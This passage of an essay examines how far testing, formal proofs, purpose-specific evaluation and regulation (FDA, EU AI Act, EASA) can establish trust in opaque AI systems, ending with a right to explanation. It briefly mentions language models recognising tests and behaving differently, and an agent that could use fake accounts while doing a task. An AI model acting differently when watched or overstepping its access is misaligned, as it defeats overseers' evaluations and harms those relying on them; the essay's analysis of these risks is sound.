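It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a language model can recognise a test and behave differently. And it assumes that somebody would notice a failure. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses bugs that automated tools rarely detect, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. For example, an online shop that accepts the same voucher twice does not crash, so a tool that checks only for crashes would miss the bug. If testers notice only a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(dn). With 10,000 clean tests and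 testers who notice one failure in ten, a billion uses could include up to 3 million failures.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than any of these. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, they would have to test for three times as long, without any failures, to be 95% confident that the software met the requirement.

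*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why regulators set a limit as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours for a critical aircraft system. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance of a failure in any of them is higher.

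Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone with no other information should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that the software will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without a failure, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the common ones appear first and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long test to be confident that it has not.

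However, Butler and Finelli calculated that the 1.1 million years fall to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can put a number on software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit, and their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), accepts that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

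Developers of language models are mostly in this later position. They can run millions of tests in parallel, so they are less short of trials than aircraft engineers were, but they have too few tests that resemble real use and too few reliable ways to recognise a bad answer.

### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

If a bridge has carried a 40-tonne lorry, engineers can infer without a test that it will carry a 30-tonne one, because they know that less weight strains the bridge less. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. A program can work for the numbers 30 and 40 but crash on 35. Neural networks can be just as abrupt. In one case, an invisible change to a photograph of a cat made a network classify it as guacamole.

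Knowing a mechanism gives people reason to extend a result to conditions they have not tested, as doctors do when a patient on lithium has weak kidneys. A hospital that uses an AI system to read X-rays might need to know only whether the system relies on the letters that mark left and right on the image. It can know this without understanding the rest of the network. If the system does rely on those letters, it will probably fail on images from a hospital that marks left and right differently.

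Mechanistic knowledge also helps people search for failures. Suppose one in a million random inputs triggers a fault. Testers would need to try about 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If they know enough to choose inputs that trigger the fault one time in 100, they need only about 300. Someone who knows that ARC's ten-weight network subtracts one number from the other would start by testing pairs of almost equal numbers.

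Strong claims about reliability nearly always depend on some knowledge of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who tests software for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that it will run for a million. The test adds so little evidence that this person must essentially have believed the claim already. Knowing why the software works could justify that belief, but a mistaken theory would produce the same confidence. Cardiologists, for example, were wrongly sure that encainide and flecainide would save lives. Strigini still sees this problem among engineers, and remarked in a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses used to claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong".

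### Outputs that people can check

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them takes some work, but anyone who is told they are 83 and 97 can check this by multiplying. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let people rely on a long proof without reading every line or understanding the AI that wrote it. The author writes each step in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that it follows from earlier ones. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects this to suit language models well. He says it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the model try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of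 Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate results.

The same method works for some properties of software. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse) by feeding them huge numbers of largely random inputs and watching for crashes. Under the rule of three, some chance of failure remains no matter how many inputs it tries. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem replaced some of these tests with proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs, covering 123 libraries, would finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check on any input under 64 MB. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds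 that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

Someone still has to judge whether Claude proved the right statement. These proofs cover programs that run as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. They do not rule out other kinds of bug. If a library read a date and returned the wrong year without crashing, the theorem would still be true. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer Alperen Keles (2026) therefore recommends naming the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Keles also points out that people still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker.

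Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two employees of Runtime Verification, a company that works on such proofs, show in *The proof is in the spec* how a correct proof can be worthless. They discuss a false claim that researchers gave an AI system to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system's version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

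This kind of mistake is not rare. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude mostly reproduced the description from the paper that introduced the general method. Its answer passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd.

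An AI that writes a proof can also do harm unrelated to the proof. A checker examines only the finished file, not what an agent with internet access did while writing it. Claude Mythos 5 could have retrieved the data that AISI had asked for and still have used fake accounts in the process. People can ignore how such an agent works only if they also confine it so that it can affect only the file.

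Many useful outputs cannot be checked completely. Keles notes that the closer software gets to its users, the harder it is to define its correctness mathematically. No formula defines a good user interface or good advice about a rash. Partial checks such as biopsies still help, although a biopsy cannot reveal a cancer that an AI system failed to mark.

### Adequacy for a purpose

A map of an underground railway is excellent for deciding where to change trains but poor for estimating how far apart two stations are, so whether it is a good map depends on its use. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that people should also judge scientific models by their adequacy for a purpose instead of their overall accuracy. She developed the idea for climate models. A model's match with past global temperatures may be weak evidence that it can predict rainfall in one region decades from now.

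For Parker, adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances. For example, the language models in Bean and colleagues' trial did well when tested alone but were inadequate when members of the public used them.

Scale can matter in the same way. A clinic that sees 2,000 patients a year could accept a system that has passed 10,000 realistic tests without a failure, because the rule of three implies fewer than one failure a year at that clinic. The same tests would reassure a company with a billion users much less.

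Parker's approach is harder to apply to general-purpose language models, because people use the same model for contracts, homework and questions about chest pain. No developer can evaluate every purpose separately. Developers can test broad groups of uses, but a model that does well on medical questions overall may still do poorly on questions about children. In practice, the hospital or company that chooses the purpose is left to do some of the evaluation.

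### Rules that tie evidence to a use

Regulators in several fields have adopted something close to Parker's view. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. It has seven steps:

1. State the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will consider.
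3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants to use AI to decide which trial participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The model would make that decision alone and a mistake could kill somebody, so the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence. In another example, an AI system checks how full each vial of a drug is, but the company also measures a sample of vials by other means. The model has less influence here, so weaker evidence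 may be enough.

If a model is inadequate, the company can collect better evidence, add safeguards, or reduce the model's influence on the decision. The draft does not require anyone to explain how a network reaches its answers. It does not cover AI used only to help discover drugs, since researchers test the resulting molecules anyway.

The framework's future is uncertain. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reported in July that turnover among the FDA's leaders had made it unclear how quickly the agency's AI plans would proceed. Medical devices come under separate rules. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is consulting on a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI. If that approach involves exams written for people, Sühr and colleagues' warning about such exams would apply.

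The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers must supply instructions that state a system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may fail. They must make the system "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret its output, and design it so that a person can override or stop it. The people who oversee it must understand its abilities and limits and guard against trusting it too much. These rules mainly require people to know where a system fails, which they can often learn without knowing how it works.

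The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

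Human oversight may protect people less than the Act suggests. Wood and Rebera point out that a person nominally in charge may be unable to intervene in time. No human is fast enough to step into high-frequency share trading, for example. Other overseers may have time but defer to the machine anyway.

Aviation regulators have long dealt with software that nobody can test enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. The usual standards for aircraft software set out how developers should specify, write and test their code, and are stricter where a failure could do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini criticized an earlier version of this approach for demanding a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could demonstrate one, accepting a method that was not sufficient. Machine learning adds a difficulty, because developers cannot trace a single weight to the requirement it serves, as they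 can with a line of ordinary code.

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Developers must define the conditions in which a system will operate, such as altitude, weather and lighting, and show that their training and test data cover those conditions. The guidance applies only to systems that stop learning before they enter service, which avoids some of the problems that updates cause in hospitals. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

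EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a network well enough. They may then have to control the remaining risk in another way, such as by adding a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and hands control to a conventional backup. If engineers can verify the monitor and the backup, they don't need to understand the network as fully.

### Sorting uses by what they require

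These rules and examples suggest four things to consider before using an opaque system: whether anyone can check its output, how closely its tests resemble the intended use, whether people can undo a mistake, and how many people a mistake could affect. The table applies them to seven uses.

| Use | Can people check the output? | Do tests resemble the use? | Reversibility and scale of harm | Understanding needed |
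|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a computer-checked proof in isolation | Yes, completely | Hardly matters | Small if the statement is right | What the proof establishes, but nothing about the AI |
| Suggesting a recipe | Mostly, by reading it | Closely enough | Usually small and easy to correct | Ordinary experience of its mistakes |
| Marking suspicious areas on breast scans | Partly, by biopsy | Closely, with similar patients and equipment | Serious for each patient, and repeated wherever hospitals use it | Trial results and the conditions that reduce accuracy |
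| Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit | Not in advance | Poorly, if the records reflect existing care | Possibly fatal | What the model relies on and how its data arose |
| Deciding who gets a loan | Rarely, since nobody sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid | Less closely as the economy changes | Reversible on appeal, but affects many people | The actual grounds for each decision |
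| Controlling an aircraft | Partly, with a monitor | Poorly for rare emergencies | Fatal, and possible across a whole fleet | The mechanism, or a backup that engineers understand |
| Running as an agent with wide access to computers | Some results, but few side effects | Poorly, if it recognises tests | Possibly permanent and very large | Why it behaves well, beyond the fact that it did in tests |

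Whether a system's mistakes can be reversed depends partly on how people set it up. Wood and Rebera give the example of an opaque system that identifies threats for security staff and wrongly flags an unarmed person. A guard who has to look at the video before anyone acts can catch the mistake, but nobody can if the same system controls a weapon that is out of contact with its operators. The system is equally opaque in both cases, yet using it to control the weapon requires far more knowledge of when it goes wrong.

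People can therefore often reduce how much they need to understand by changing how they use an AI system. They can add an independent check, limit what the system can do, or start with a few users and expand as evidence accumulates, much as in adaptive management of fisheries. Starting small can still miss rare failures, and an irreversible mistake may be unacceptable even once.

Nobody can yet provide the understanding that the table requires for its last use, agents with wide access, so applying the table strictly would rule them out. Defenders of these agents could object that this ignores what people lose by waiting. The objection is reasonable when the alternative is also dangerous. A hospital without a radiologist, for example, may gain from a system that a better-staffed hospital would reject. The objection is weaker for agents with wide access, because a company can usually get much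 of the benefit by giving the agent less access.

### Whether reliability is enough for the people affected

The loan row requires that people know the actual grounds for each decision, and the risk of error is only one reason for this. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them, because they have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. Someone who knows a bank's rules can change her finances to qualify, and can object if the bank applied a rule wrongly or if the rule itself is unfair. An opaque system could prevent her from doing either, however accurate it is.

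An overall success rate is also little comfort to someone who may be one of the failures. If a bank's system decides 100,000 applications and is right about 95% of them, it is wrong about 5,000 people, and the success rate doesn't show which ones. Some of them could spot the mistake if they knew the grounds for the decision, for example if the bank had confused them with someone else.

England's A-level grades in 2020 show how much knowing a rule can matter. Schools had closed because of the pandemic, so officials used an algorithm to set the grades, which decide who gets into university. Mayo (2022) recalls in *The AI/ML Wars* that the algorithm took account of how each school's earlier pupils had done, which tended to lower grades for students from less advantaged areas. One student objected that "your efforts overcoming adversity, it doesn't matter". The government abandoned the grades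 within days. Students could object to the rule because they knew about it, and the objection would have been fair even if most of the grades were accurate. A neural network could have learned to use the same information without anybody noticing.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject Vredenburgh's conclusion, arguing in *No Right to an Explanation* that in most cases no such right exists. A more limited reply is that the right exists but does not require much knowledge of how the system works internally. A rejected applicant needs to know which facts counted against her and what would have changed the result, but not what every neuron did. A bank could also let her appeal to an employee who decides the case again without the system and gives reasons.

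This reply is right about how much an applicant needs to know, but the bank has to give her the real reasons. Mayo quotes an article by Boris Babic and colleagues that calls the benefit of explanations added afterwards "fool's gold", because the reasons they give may have played no part in the decision. A bank that uses an opaque system therefore needs enough mechanistic knowledge to tell whether its stated reasons are true. Otherwise it should use a readable model. Rudin has proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

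If the opaque system is clearly better, honoring a right to an explanation means using a worse one. Whether that is justified depends on whether the two sides want the same thing and who has the final say. A bank and an applicant may want different things, and the bank decides. A patient and a radiologist both want to find any cancer, and the patient can refuse treatment, so she may reasonably prefer the system that finds more cancers, even if nobody can explain it. A hospital that uses a model to ration beds is more like the bank. A patient it sends home cannot overrule the decision, but if she knew the reasons for it, she might be able to tell the doctor what the model had missed.
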